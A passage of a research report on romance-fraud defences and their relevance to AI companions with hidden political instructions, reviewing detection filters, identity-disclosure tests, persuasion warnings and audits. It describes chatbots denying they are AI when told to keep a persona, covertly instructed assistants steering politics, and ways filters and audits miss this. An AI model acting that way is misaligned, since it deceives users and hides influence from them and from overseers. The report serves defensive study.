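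The volunteers also had an easier task after the trial than during it. They knew that exactly one partner was an AI, and they had another partner for comparison. A fraud victim normally has neither advantage. Someone whose companion has a hidden political sponsor would be in a similar position, with no reason to suspect a sponsor and no unsponsored version for comparison.

### Which signs carry over to an AI companion?

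Many signs of fraud reveal that someone is lying about who they are. These signs can still help people spot a chatbot posing as a person, but they are of little use to people who know they are talking to an AI.

| Sign in romance fraud | Chatbot posing as a person | AI companion |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger makes the first contact | Still useful | Disappears, because the user usually seeks out the companion |
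| Poor spelling and grammar | Mostly disappears | Disappears |
| Refusal to meet or appear on video | Still useful, but video can be faked | Disappears, because nobody expects a meeting |
| Moving to a private channel | Still useful | Disappears, because the chat is already private |
| Rapid warmth and constant availability | Weak sign | Normal product behaviour |
| Hurt when the user tries to leave | Still useful | Weak sign, because some apps do this anyway |
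| Turning the conversation to the hidden aim | Still useful | Possibly useful |
| Affection that depends on compliance | Still useful | Possibly useful |
| Discouraging other people or sources | Still useful | Possibly useful |
| Requests that grow | Still useful | Possibly useful |

In 2023, Wang advised people to watch for mistakes in spelling and grammar, because many scammers who claim to live in English-speaking countries don't live there. Language models have since made that advice nearly useless. Video calls are also becoming weaker evidence of identity. Scam insiders told Gressel and colleagues that scammers routinely use face-swapping software for short "verification" calls.

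Rapid warmth is very weak evidence that an AI companion is designed to manipulate a user's politics. Companies sell these products partly for their warmth, so nearly every companion on the market shows this sign.

### Four signs of a possible political aim

The last four signs in the table are inferred from fraud, and nobody appears to have tested them on AI companions. They concern what a companion tries to get the user to think or do, so they don't depend on a false identity.

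A companion that brings up a policy or party unprompted would be the political equivalent of a scammer bringing up money. Politics is uncommon in conversations with chatbots, so this might stand out. A single remark would mean little, since a complaint about rent invites a comment on housing policy. It would be more suspicious if the companion kept returning to rent control from unrelated subjects and always took the same side. Users would probably notice a crude attempt like Grok's more easily than occasional remarks that fit the conversation.

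Affection that depends on agreement might be a more revealing sign, because AI companions normally agree with their users too readily. A companion that turned cold whenever a user defended rent control, and warm again when she gave in, would also resemble the scammers who threatened to end the relationship over money. However, Chen and Hiniker's interviewees found that some companion characters are jealous or critical for no political reason, so the user would have to notice whether the coldness followed her opinions or was part of the character.

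A companion might also discourage the user from trusting other people or sources, though it should warn people about an unreliable website and may be right to suggest keeping away from a violent former husband. It would be more worrying if the companion disparaged everyone who held the opposing view, or asked the user to keep their political conversations secret. Outside role-play, it is hard to think of an innocent reason to ask for secrecy. A companion could also isolate someone without criticising anybody, by taking up their time.

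Finally, the companion's requests might grow, for instance from signing a petition to donating money. Many apps already push users to buy subscriptions or extra messages, so a request for money wouldn't by itself reveal a political aim. A user has more reason to wonder whose purposes a march serves if the companion proposes it after months of smaller favours than if she asks for help organising it.

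These signs would not reveal a companion that only encouraged a general distrust of officials. They could also appear without anyone planning them, for instance if a model had picked up a political lean in training. At most, they would give the user a reason to check the companion's claims against other sources.

### How researchers could test the list

Researchers would first need to know how often each sign appears in ordinary AI companions. Suppose one companion in 1,000 has a hidden political instruction, and a sign appears in 60% of those and 2% of the others. Among 100,000 companions, the sign would appear in 60 with the instruction and about 2,000 without it. Only about 3% of users who saw the sign would have a companion with the instruction. If the sign appeared in just 0.1% of ordinary companions, that share would rise to about 38%. A useful sign must therefore be very rare in ordinary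 companions, even if many manipulative ones don't show it either.

Velez and colleagues' experiment produced conversations with both a covertly instructed assistant and an unmodified one. Researchers could read these conversations without knowing which assistant was which, and record each time the assistant brought up politics unprompted. This would test only the first of the four signs, because nobody had told the covert assistant to withdraw affection, isolate users or ask them for favours. To test the other three, researchers would have to build companions that did these things and compare them with ordinary ones, with consent and safeguards for the participants.

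A further experiment could test whether the list helps users. Researchers would give the list to a random half of participants and give a random half of the AI companions a hidden political instruction. Participants would report any suspicions every week, before learning whether their companion had the instruction. To be helpful, the list would have to lead participants to identify more of the companions with the instruction without making them suspect many more of those without it.

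## Which defences have reduced romance fraud?

Many victims of romance fraud explain away the warning signs, so banks, phone companies, online platforms and police have tried to stop the fraud without relying on victims to recognise it. These organisations often publish figures on their own activity, such as how many scam websites they took down, but a defence has worked only if people lose less money, stop paying a scammer or never start paying one.

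Academic research provides little evidence on which defences have reduced romance fraud. Of the 26 studies that Lazarus and colleagues reviewed, 15 dealt with victims, eight with offenders and three with the general public. Most of the evidence on defences comes from the organisations that run them, which have a reason to report success.

### Losses in 2025

National figures don't show a general fall in romance fraud. British banks recorded their highest ever romance fraud losses in 2025, according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), and victims reported far higher losses to the police, according to KnowBe4's *Romance Scams Cost UK Victims £102 Million Last Year* (2026). The National Anti-Scam Centre's *Targeting scams* (2026) shows a fall in Australia across five combined data sources, but one of them, the Scamwatch reporting service, recorded a rise. In the US, the FBI put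 losses from romance and similar confidence scams at $929 million.

| Source | Romance losses in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| British banks | £39.2 million | Losses up 23% |
| British police | £102 million | Reports up 29% |
| Australia, combined sources | A$139.9 million | Losses down 10.8% |
| Australia, Scamwatch only | A$28.6 million | Losses up 21.8% |

The British totals differ partly because the banks' figure covers only transfers that customers authorised themselves. The FCA also found that bank investigators sometimes left out cash withdrawals, card payments and gift cards. Police think reports have risen partly because victims are more willing to come forward.

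The A$17 million fall in Australian romance scam losses could be real or could come from how organisations classify scams. Losses from "other" scams, outside the five main types, rose by A$290 million. If 6% of that increase belonged under romance scams, there would have been no fall.

### Holding payments, checking names and warning customers

A bank can hold an unusual payment until the customer speaks to staff. This gives victims time to think, which scammers try to prevent by setting deadlines. In one case the FCA reviewed, a customer tried to make five payments to the same new recipient in a day. The bank's software held the last two for review, and the bank prevented further losses.

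Payment holds work less well after a few small payments have gone through, because the bank then treats the recipient as trusted and is less likely to flag later payments. The average British romance scam involved 9.7 payments in 2025, more than any other type of scam that UK Finance records. Scammers also seem to have adapted to stricter checks by getting victims to split large sums into smaller payments, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026).

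Payee checks compare the name the customer types with the name on the receiving account, and warn the customer if the two don't match. Britain's largest banking groups introduced them from 2020, but romance fraud cases still rose from 2,325 that year to 6,335 in 2025. The rise might have been steeper without the checks. The checks only catch a false name, so a scammer can give the victim the real name of a money mule, someone whose account receives stolen money and passes it on, and invent a reason for paying that person.

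Warnings have a better record against criminals who pose as the police or the victim's bank. These cases fell from 29,406 in 2021 to 6,016 in 2025, and UK Finance thinks advertising campaigns and warnings during payment are the likely reason. Over the same period, romance cases nearly doubled. Some criminals may have switched scams. But a bank can also tell its customers that it will never ask them to move money to a "safe account". No rule this simple works for romance, because real partners sometimes ask for money.

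### Bank staff who question the payment

Trained staff can ask about the particular relationship, which isn't possible with a standard warning. The FCA describes staff who helped victims check a partner's photographs with a reverse image search, or disproved parts of the partner's story online. One employee shared case studies of romance scams and asked the victim to look for similarities. When the bank rang again, the victim also suspected a scam, and the bank prevented further losses. Another bank made 11 calls to one victim over six weeks. At a firm that relied heavily on standard chat scripts, nearly every case the FCA reviewed turned out badly.

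This work, which banks call "breaking the spell", is slow. The Nightly's *Big banks are now providing emotional support to their customers* quotes an employee of ANZ, an Australian bank, who has spent hours on the phone helping victims do their own research so that they see for themselves that they are being scammed. Scammers respond by coaching victims on what to tell the bank. Some also direct victims to open an account with another firm, which doesn't know their usual spending.

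British bank staff can also call the police under the Banking Protocol, which stopped £54.7 million of fraudulent branch transfers in 2023, according to Which?'s *Fraudsters stole £1.17bn from victims in 2023*. That figure covers every kind of fraud, and some of those customers may have paid later by another route. Firms told the FCA that police intervention doesn't always work while the customer is still under the scammer's influence. Branch staff get few chances to step in, since victims made about 1% of scam payments in branches in 2025 and 79% through mobile banking.

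### Making banks pay for the losses

Since October 2024, British banks and payment firms have had to reimburse most people who are tricked into transferring money within the UK. The sending and receiving firms each pay half, up to a total of £85,000 per claim. This gave receiving firms a new reason to look for mule accounts.

This rule has the best evidence on outcomes of any bank measure. Frontier Economics, a consultancy, found that the value of scam payments through the UK's main transfer system was about 21% lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The Payment Systems Regulator, which wrote the rule and commissioned the evaluation, attributes the whole fall to the rule. Frontier is more cautious and attributes at least part of the fall to it.

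The rule applied to every firm at once, so Frontier had no comparison group and instead looked at which firms had improved. The five with the highest rates of incoming scam money cut those rates by between 52% and 94%, while none of the five with the lowest rates cut them by more than 23%. The firms with the most to lose improved the most, as one would expect if the rule had worked, but firms with unusually bad figures in one year often do better the next year anyway.

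Whether romance fraud fell is much less clear. Frontier's main estimate counts only scams that victims reported within six months of paying, and romance victims often take longer. If a woman sent a scammer money in June 2025 and discovered the fraud in March 2026, Frontier would miss her payment because it collected its data in December 2025. UK Finance would count it in 2026, when her bank closed the claim.

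Frontier Economics found a fall in romance fraud when it separated the types of scam, but it calls those results indicative because it couldn't adjust them for late reporting. UK Finance (2026) objects that late reporting makes the method undercount romance scams. UK Finance's own figures instead include scams from before the rule, because they count claims that banks closed in 2025. Neither set of figures is enough to establish whether the rule reduced romance fraud.

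Some fraud probably also moved to payments the rule doesn't cover, such as transfers abroad. Losses on those transfers rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Even if the rule caused that entire increase, the increase would offset only about half of the £73 million fall. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, though they were already growing before the rule began.

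Reimbursement helps victims even when it prevents nothing. They got back 67% of the romance losses that UK banks recorded in 2025.

### Identity checks and message scanning on dating apps

A dating app can ask new users for a selfie and compare it with their profile pictures or an identity document. It could also use software to detect fake pictures, as Wang recommends. Either check should stop a lone scammer who has only stolen photographs. An organised group can get past these checks by buying identity documents or, like the Chinese dating-app studio, hiring real people for video calls.

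There appear to be no published figures on whether apps with identity checks have fewer victims. This is a serious gap because 85% of the cases the FCA reviewed began on online platforms. Without such figures, users can infer little more from a verification badge than that somebody passed a check.

There is also no evidence on whether scanning messages for signs of romance fraud reduces it. Wang and colleagues suggest that dating apps look for words such as "money" and "bank", then warn the target. The warning would be well timed, arriving just as the scammer brought up money. But it would also interrupt honest couples, and the app couldn't scan anything once the pair had moved to WhatsApp, which scammers tend to suggest early. The software may also find little before money comes up, since most of a romance scam reads like ordinary courtship.

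### Takedowns and shared data in Australia

A scammer needs a profile, a way to send messages and somewhere to receive money, and each company involved normally sees only its own part. Australia set up the National Anti-Scam Centre in July 2023 to combine this information. For example, if a bank reports the cryptocurrency wallet a victim was about to pay, an exchange can block other people's payments to it.

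The National Anti-Scam Centre ran a taskforce on romance scams in the second half of 2025. The Centre reports referring 377 websites, email addresses and accounts for removal or blocking, as well as referring 1,004 suspicious transactions and 168 cryptocurrency wallets. These counts don't show whether the referrals saved anyone money. The taskforce also trialled having banks refer customers who were still involved with a scammer to support organisations, but the banks referred few people.

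The Centre estimates that its website takedowns in 2025 prevented A$89.4 million in losses from scams of all kinds. It based this on the average loss people report per website, so the estimate assumes that each site would have gone on to cause the average loss and that the scammer didn't open another.

Australia's total scam losses are better evidence. They fell by about a third, from A$3.1 billion in 2022 to A$2.0 billion in 2024, before rising by 7.8% in 2025. The Centre opened midway through the fall and may have contributed to it, but measures that banks and phone companies took on their own may have too.

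Blocking scam texts shows how a defence can succeed without reducing overall losses. Australian phone companies blocked over 153 million scam texts in 2025. People reported 29,058 scam approaches by text that year, down from 77,365 in 2024, according to MPA's *Scam losses rise to $2.18bn despite steadier reporting*. Over the same year, losses from scams that began online rose by 21%. Romance scammers mostly find their victims online, so blocking texts was unlikely to reduce romance fraud much.

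AUSTRAC, Australia's financial intelligence agency, focused on machines that exchange cash for cryptocurrency. Working with police, it estimated that 85% of the heaviest users were scam victims acting under pressure or people involved in moving criminal money. In Tasmania, all of the top 15 users were victims, with combined losses of A$2.5 million. AUSTRAC has since limited cash deposits to A$5,000 and made scam warnings compulsory. A limit slows losses, which gives relatives or police more time to intervene, but a determined victim can make several deposits or pay another way.

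### Letters to suspected victims

In Project Sunbird, which began in 2013, authorities in Western Australia wrote to people who were still sending money to suspected scammers. Police examined records of transfers to Benin, Ghana, Nigeria, Sierra Leone and Togo. They excluded business payments and money African migrants were sending to relatives, according to WA ScamNet's *Operation/Project Sunbird*. The police and the state's consumer protection agency then sent a joint letter to the remaining senders. They addressed the first letter to the household, which gave relatives a chance to read it too. Anyone who kept sending money got a second letter, addressed to them personally, which stressed that they should stop.

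WA ScamNet's *2015 Scams Review* found that 78% of recipients stopped sending money to the five countries in the three months after the first letter. That figure fell to 72% with longer monitoring. After the second letter, 62% stopped at first, and 50% after longer monitoring. This group had kept sending money after the first letter, so they were probably harder to convince.

Project Sunbird has the most direct evidence of any defence that victims stopped paying, but it had no control group. Some people would have stopped anyway because they ran out of money or grew suspicious. Others may have kept paying by a route the police weren't watching. Cross (2016), in *Fraudsters change tactics as a crackdown cuts some losses*, supports the project but reports that scammers had begun asking victims to send money via other countries, prepaid cards and Australian mule accounts. Some of the victims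 she interviewed found a transfer to an Australian account reassuring because they knew sending money overseas was risky.

Reported losses from relationship scams in Western Australia fell by 55%, from A$10.9 million in 2014 to A$4.9 million in 2015. But only 98 people reported such losses in 2015, so a few very large cases could change the total a lot. The amount that people sent to the five countries in suspected romance and investment fraud fell less, by 26%.

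The police could have tested the letters without denying anyone help. If they couldn't contact everyone at once, they could have chosen the order at random and compared people who had received a letter with those still waiting. They would have needed to follow both groups for longer than three months, because victims often relapse.

Letters were not enough for some people, so detectives planned to visit 20 suspected victims in the town of Broome who had together sent more than A$76,000 to Africa, according to SBS's *Broome scam victims 'need convincing'*.

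The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) describes a similar effort, Operation Level Up, which looks for people who are losing money to fake cryptocurrency investments. It notified 3,780 victims in 2025, and 78% of them hadn't known they were being scammed, according to KTVU's *Crypto fraud tops FBI's annual crime report*. The FBI estimates that the warnings saved them more than $225 million, or about $60,000 each. The estimate depends on a guess about how much more each person would have paid without a warning.

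Reported losses to these investment scams still rose 24% in 2025, from $5.8 billion in 2024, according to the IRS's *Scam Center Strike Force announces results*. If the FBI's estimate is right, the operation saved a sum equal to about 3% of those losses. Contacting victims could therefore work very well for the people it reaches without visibly reducing the national total.

Friends can also persuade someone to check for a scam. The National Anti-Scam Centre describes the case of Lisa, who was preparing to send US$2,500 to a man she had met on a dating site. She confided in a friend, who suggested the Centre's 20-question relationship check. Lisa recognised the man's behaviour in the questions, sent nothing and stopped replying. This is a single success story, reported by the agency that wrote the questionnaire. The friend's approach resembles that of the bank staff who had some success, because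 it gave Lisa a way to conclude for herself that she was being scammed.

### Messages to the scammers

Wang and colleagues tried to deter scammers in live conversations by sending messages such as a warning that someone had been arrested for the same crime and was facing prison. Scammers who received such messages replied less often, and those who did seek further contact were more likely to admit that they had done something wrong.

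The experiment measured scammers' replies rather than victims' losses, and a scammer who stops answering a researcher can soon write to somebody else. The threat of prison may also do little to deter a trafficked worker who is already held captive.

Some Australian companies waste scammers' time instead. Commonwealth Bank uses thousands of chatbots that keep scammers talking and gather information about their methods. TPG Telecom's trial of similar chatbots has wasted seven months of scammers' time in total. The lost time hurts a criminal group when people do the talking, but it would matter much less if the group used chatbots too. The information the bank collects might then be more valuable than the time it wastes.

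### Would these defences work against political influence?

Payment controls would lose most of their value against political persuasion, because a change of opinion involves no payment. A bank could hold a large donation that an AI companion had encouraged, but it has no such control over a vote, which nobody can reverse once it is cast. The UK's reimbursement rule also depends on charging firms a definite sum for each failure, and nobody could calculate what a firm owes a user whose view of rent control has changed.

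The sponsor's payments might still make the influence detectable. If a lobby group pays the creator of a popular character, the platform or a bank could have a record of it. Platforms could ask creators who is funding them, much as banks look for money mules. This wouldn't help against a company that changes its own chatbot's system prompt, because no outside payment is involved.

The warnings about bank impersonation gave people a rule with almost no exceptions, and it is hard to write a similar rule for politics. For example, "an AI companion should never discuss politics" would be wrong whenever a user asked about an election.

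Identity checks could make it harder to run large numbers of political bots that pose as people. They wouldn't have stopped the Tinder election bot of 2017, because it used the profiles of real volunteers, who could have passed them. They would also do little against an official companion, since nobody is pretending that it is human. In that case, it would be more useful to check the people who create and pay for the characters.

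Takedowns and data sharing could work against an outsider's bots much as they do against scammers, with the same weakness that the operator can open new accounts. They are poorly suited to an official companion app, which isn't a fake account. Removing the app would cut off every user who relies on it, including those who never heard a political argument from it.

Scanning messages for politics would be far more troubling than scanning them for fraud. A request for money from a new online partner is suspicious in itself, but an argument about rent control is normally lawful speech, and flagging it would require someone to monitor private political conversations.

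Deterrent messages seem the weakest defence against chatbots. The threat of prison cannot deter a chatbot, and the people who run it may be breaking no law or working for a foreign government that protects them.

Contact from a trusted outsider seems the most likely to carry over to political persuasion, because its effect doesn't depend on money. But it would be harder to find the people to contact. The police found Project Sunbird's recipients in financial records, but only the chat logs would show who had heard covert political arguments. The company that holds those logs could write to everyone who had talked to a character with a hidden sponsor and tell them who had paid for it, but it would have a strong reason not to if it was behind the arguments itself.

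The sender would also matter. People may accept a police letter about fraud, but if the government wrote to tell them that someone had manipulated their political views, they could see the letter as an attack on those views. Governments could also abuse such letters to discredit their opponents. An independent election regulator might be more credible, and a friend or relative more credible still. Nobody appears to have tested whether such contact would lead people to reconsider a political view they had picked up from an AI companion.

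## Which safeguards work inside chatbots and for their users?

Unlike a scam, political persuasion involves no payment to trace or block, so a defence has to work on the conversation or the user. Most available tests involve scams or openly persuasive chatbots, and only some of their results apply to a companion chatbot with a hidden political aim.

### Filters that read one message at a time

AI companies offer developers filters, which are separate models that flag harmful messages. Gressel and colleagues tested three filters, from Meta, OpenAI and Google, on 250 invented romance-baiting conversations. GPT-4.1 wrote the conversations, each covering a week of contact and trust-building, and three experts on these scams reviewed 40% of them. None of the filters correctly detected a scam. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8% of the conversations, but always because of a harmless message. In one case,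 it labeled affectionate teasing as harassment.

Meta's filter, Llama Guard 3, did much better on other frauds, catching 97.6% of invented tax scams and 75.6% of scams in which a buyer pretends to have overpaid. Tax scams contain urgent threats, so a single message can reveal them. The other two filters also missed these frauds because they mainly detect abusive language.

In romance-baiting, the evidence is in how the messages fit together. A man mentions that his investments are doing well, asks about a woman's savings a week later, and then talks about the house they might buy. An honest partner might say any of these things. A filter that reads each message separately can't connect them, and reading more messages mainly adds false alarms. At 40 messages a day, a week's conversation contains 280. A filter that wrongly flagged one message in 1,300 would flag about a fifth of such conversations,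 which is close to what OpenAI's did.

The test was difficult for the filters because the conversations ended before anyone asked for money, which real scammers eventually do. A political conversation might never contain anything as revealing, since each argument about rent control would look normal by itself.

### Software that follows the whole conversation

Tan, Igarashi and Echizen (2026) tested *HRGuard*, a filter that keeps a running score. A language model checks each turn of the conversation for signs of manipulation. Emotional pressure adds 2 points, isolating someone adds 3 and financial grooming adds 5, while a refusal to help with manipulation takes points off. At each turn, HRGuard keeps 85% of the previous total and adds the new score. It ends the conversation if one turn scores at least 5 or the total reaches 6. If four turns in a row score 2 each, the total goes from 2 to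 3.7, 5.1 and then 6.4, so HRGuard ends the conversation at the fourth turn, although no single turn scored high enough to end it.

HRGuard can check the user's requests before the model replies, the model's replies, or both. Researchers tested it on 1,000 invented five-turn conversations, with eight models, including versions of Llama, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek, answering the users. In half the conversations, the user wanted help manipulating someone, for example by timing messages to keep a lonely person attached, and in the other half, the user feared being manipulated.

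| Safeguard | Manipulative users who got harmful help |
|---|---|
| None | 78.9% |
| A general instruction to be safe | 52.9% |
| HRGuard checks requests | 13.0% |
| HRGuard checks replies | 10.1% |
| HRGuard checks both | 0% |

The averages of 13.0% and 10.1% are misleading because one model accounted for most of the failures in each case. Checking replies cut harmful help to below 1% on seven models but made no difference on Qwen2.5-14B. Checking requests also made no difference on Llama-3.1-8B. A company would therefore have to test a filter on its own model.

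When the researchers reworded the requests to make their purpose less obvious, harmful help from Qwen2.5-7B rose from 0% to 11.6% with the check on requests. It stayed at 0% with the check on replies, presumably because a plan for manipulating someone looks much the same however the user asked for it.

In the main tests, the researchers also told HRGuard which users were the manipulators, which it wouldn't know in practice. Without that information, it wrongly blocked 7.6% of conversations with potential victims on one model and 5.2% on another. These mistakes are hard to avoid because someone describing a controlling partner will mention the same threats and secrecy as the partner would.

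The size of the benefit is uncertain too, because the AI models that judged the results disagreed. Across all conversations without safeguards, GPT-4o-mini flagged harmful help in 41% and Qwen2.5-7B in only 9%. Both flagged much less with HRGuard, but a small Llama model flagged more with it than without. Human reviewers agreed only moderately with one another about what counted as harmful help.

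HRGuard was designed to stop a chatbot from helping its user manipulate another person. In political steering, the operator may be the manipulator, and an operator with a hidden aim would leave the filter out. A platform could still use a similar filter on characters that outsiders create, but someone would first have to decide which political behaviour earns points.

Other detectors are at an earlier stage. In *PreScam*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested language models on real scam conversations. The models recognised some cues but struggled to follow how the danger grew from turn to turn. Smaller models trained on the task were much better than general ones at predicting when a conversation would end. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) describes a detector that keeps a summary of the conversation so far. Only 12 of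 its 278 test conversations are romance scams, so one mistake would change its score on those by about eight percentage points.

A detector could also help the potential victim. *Real-time Chatbot Romance Scam Detection in Stage Classification* (2026) describes a chatbot that reads messages from the Line app, matches them to Whitty's seven stages of a romance scam and gives advice. Without seeing the rest of the conversation, the chatbot correctly classified 13 of 14 messages from the stage in which the scam continues after the first payment, but by then the victim has already lost money.

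### Will a chatbot admit to being one?

When Gressel and colleagues told models to keep up a human persona, the models never admitted to being AI.

Newer models vary widely in how often they disclose that they are AI. For *RealityTest* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute gave 17 text models roles such as a customer service agent or a companion and asked them directly whether they were AI. With no instruction to hide it, the share of answers in which they disclosed it ranged from 8% to 92% across models. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate, while GPT-5.1 reached 86% and GPT-4o only 13%. When the researchers added a one-sentence instruction to hide it, even the six best text and speech models disclosed it only 3% to 27% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 fell below 5%, compared with nearly 90% when it had no role to play.

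Professional roles have a similar effect. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) tested models with questions about where their expertise came from. Models revealed that they were AI in over 99% of answers when they had no role, but in 36% when they played a professional. The share was 60% for a financial adviser and 24% for a neurosurgeon.

People often don't ask whether they are talking to an AI, either. The institute described uncertain situations to 784 people in 49 countries and had them write or say what they would reply to find out. People asked directly in only 31% of the replies. Direct questions were less common in dating situations, probably because they might offend a real match. The wording of a direct question also affected the answer more than the choice of model did.

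If a chatbot admits to being AI, the user can believe it, but a denial is very weak evidence that they're talking to a person, because a real person and most chatbots instructed to pose as human would both deny being AI.

In *Disclosure By Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should build honesty about being an AI into the model itself, because app makers can leave out an on-screen label. The chatbot would always answer truthfully when someone asked whether it was human, but could stay in character when someone asked whether it was their girlfriend, since that is a question about its role. This seems a sensible compromise for companion chatbots. It would be less effective for downloadable models, because a skilled operator could train the behaviour out.

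Users of an ordinary companion chatbot would learn more by asking it whether anyone had told it to promote a political view. Nobody appears to have systematically tested whether chatbots answer that question truthfully.

### Does an AI label make the argument weaker?

Telling people that they were talking to an AI, a possible safeguard, did not make them take its arguments less seriously in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025). A chatbot argued with 955 people against a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief that each of them held. The researchers told some people that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert. Belief fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracies and 5 for the other beliefs, whichever they were told. Only 45% of the "expert" group clearly described their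 partner as human, and 21% suspected an AI, but excluding those who suspected an AI didn't change the result.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) came to the same conclusion about written messages on four public policies.

*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) did find that a chatbot was less persuasive when it was labelled as an AI. The chatbot argued against conspiracy theories about COVID-19, and some participants believed it was a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. Compared with a control group, belief in the theories fell by 13.8 points with the human label and by 7.9 with the AI label, so the AI label reduced the effect by about two-fifths. Participants also thought the supposed human was more neutral.

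The researchers left out 87 people who doubted they were talking to a human, which may have made the human-label group more trusting than the AI-label group. Those 87 were similar to the rest in age, education and initial belief, so leaving them out probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people pay more attention to the source when a subject affects their health, and that the public has become more wary of chatbots. If they are right about health, a label might also have some effect when a companion talks about a user's rent.

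These experiments are most relevant to bots that pose as people. They suggest that a label might make such a bot less persuasive on some subjects, in addition to any embarrassment it causes the operator. They can't show how a label would affect someone who has been friends with a bot for months.

### Warnings about an attempt to persuade

People may learn more from a warning that a chatbot is trying to persuade them than from a label saying it is an AI. In July 2026, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* tested both on 1,500 people in the UK, using the most effective persuasion instructions from Hackenburg and colleagues. The chatbot was less persuasive when people were told that it intended to persuade them.

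*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) provides the best estimate of how much a warning helps. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans talked to a chatbot that argued against their political views. Some first read a few sentences explaining that people can instruct chatbots to persuade, and that chatbots may present information selectively. The warning reduced the change in their views by 48% (95% confidence interval: 37% to 59%).

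The warning reduced how far people moved by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. People without a warning moved by about 8.4 points, so the reduction looks closer to a quarter than a half. The figures differ mainly because the researchers calculated a percentage reduction for each topic before combining them, and because the 8.4-point estimate is very uncertain.

Some participants also learned which side the chatbot would argue for, but this didn't measurably increase their protection. That is encouraging for defending against covert persuasion, because nobody can write a specific warning about a campaign they don't know exists. Warning participants didn't significantly reduce their trust in AI.

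Telling people that a chatbot is politically biased also makes it less persuasive. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT argue with 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most economists on a subject such as trade, tax cuts or rent control. Before the conversation, some read that ChatGPT had learned from sources that favoured the opposing party. The strongest version of this message reduced the change in their beliefs by 28%, and a milder one by 23%. Transcripts suggest that people who read the strongest message argued back more rather than losing interest.

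In that experiment, however, the chatbot was telling people what most economists believe, and the accusation made them less likely to accept it. Among people who strongly held the economic misconception, 34% reversed their view without the accusation, but only 22% did so after its strongest version. The accusation also slightly reduced trust in AI. A politician could use the same method to turn supporters against an accurate chatbot, so a warning helps users only if whoever issues it has judged the chatbot correctly.

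Not every warning has worked. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) told some believers in conspiracy theories that the AI would try to change their minds, and it persuaded them about as well as it did without the warning. The AI became substantially less persuasive only when it was instructed to argue without facts. Strong evidence may persuade people even when they are on their guard, whereas arguments about political values may not. But the warned group had only 132 people, and the researchers had planned the experiment to detect a halving of the effect, so they could easily have missed a reduction of 28%.

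| Study | What people learned | Change in the persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|
| Boissin and colleagues | The partner was an AI, not an expert | No significant difference |
| Ballot and colleagues | The partner was an AI, not a person | About 43% smaller |
| Orchinik and Rand | Chatbots may have instructions to persuade | 48% smaller |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | The chatbot was biased against their party | 23% to 28% smaller |
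| Costello and colleagues | The AI would try to change their mind | No significant reduction |

All of these people talked to an unfamiliar chatbot, and those who received a warning had just read it. Someone using a companion chatbot would need to remember the warning for months. Gausen and colleagues point out that people get used to on-screen notices and stop paying attention to them.

Warnings also could help most when persuasion is open. Covert argument had so little effect in Velez and colleagues' experiment that a warning that halved it would make no noticeable difference. Halving the effect of an overt conversation would prevent about ten times as much change. An app might therefore do best to show the warning when a user asks how to vote, rather than at the start of every chat.

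### Making companions less warm

Kirk and colleagues found that people became less attached to a chatbot with less relationship-seeking behaviour, so a company could reduce attachment by making its companion slightly less warm. This might also make it more accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, trained five models to give warmer replies, and the models' error rate on factual and medical questions rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points. When the user stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap was also unusually large when the user sounded sad, as many users of companions do.

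Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute the explanation that training models to be warmer makes them less accurate. They trained models on similar conversations without making the replies warmer, and many scores still fell. On one test of truthfulness, a Llama model's score fell nine percentage points whether or not it was trained on warmer replies. They conclude that the main problem was training on casual conversations that don't resemble the test questions.

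But Ibrahim and colleagues had done a similar check. They trained two models on the same conversations with colder replies, and those models did about as well as the originals or better. Warmth probably causes some of the errors, but the two papers don't show how many.

A chatbot can be warmer about some things than others. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to be warm at all times, its score on general knowledge questions fell from 73% to 62%. When they told it to be warm about feelings and direct about facts, there was no such loss. A companion chatbot could likewise comfort someone about her divorce and answer plainly when she asks about rent control.

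This would make the companion a better source of information, but it wouldn't remove a hidden instruction. Yazan and colleagues found that a neutral assistant was more persuasive than a warm one. Making a companion less warm might therefore weaken the user's attachment to it without making its arguments any less persuasive.

### Looking for a hidden instruction

A single user can't tell whether her companion treats politics differently from other companions, but an independent auditor could find out by sending it the same messages every week and comparing the answers. Velez and colleagues similarly replayed real conversations while preparing their experiment, to see how often their assistant would mention universal basic income (UBI).

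During the experiment, the assistant with the covert instruction mentioned UBI in about 3.4% of conversations. Suppose an ordinary assistant does so in 0.5%. In 1,000 test conversations, an auditor would expect about 34 mentions from the first and five from the second, a difference far too large to be explained by chance. A user who has 65 conversations in eight weeks would expect about two mentions from the first and none from the second, which gives her almost no evidence of a covert instruction.

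A badly designed audit could still miss the instruction. Velez and colleagues' assistant argued against each person's existing view, so an auditor who averaged all the answers might conclude that it was balanced. The auditor would need to use test accounts that express different opinions and examine the answers to each group separately.

The team also used a second model to find closing paragraphs that brought up UBI awkwardly, and removed them before anyone saw them. An auditor who tested only the underlying model would see different text from the users. Auditors have to test the finished app, using accounts that are weeks old and based in different places, in case the operator targets long-standing users or people in marginal seats. In *RealityTest*, small changes in wording made a large difference to the answers, so an auditor would also need many versions of each question, preferably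 written by real users.

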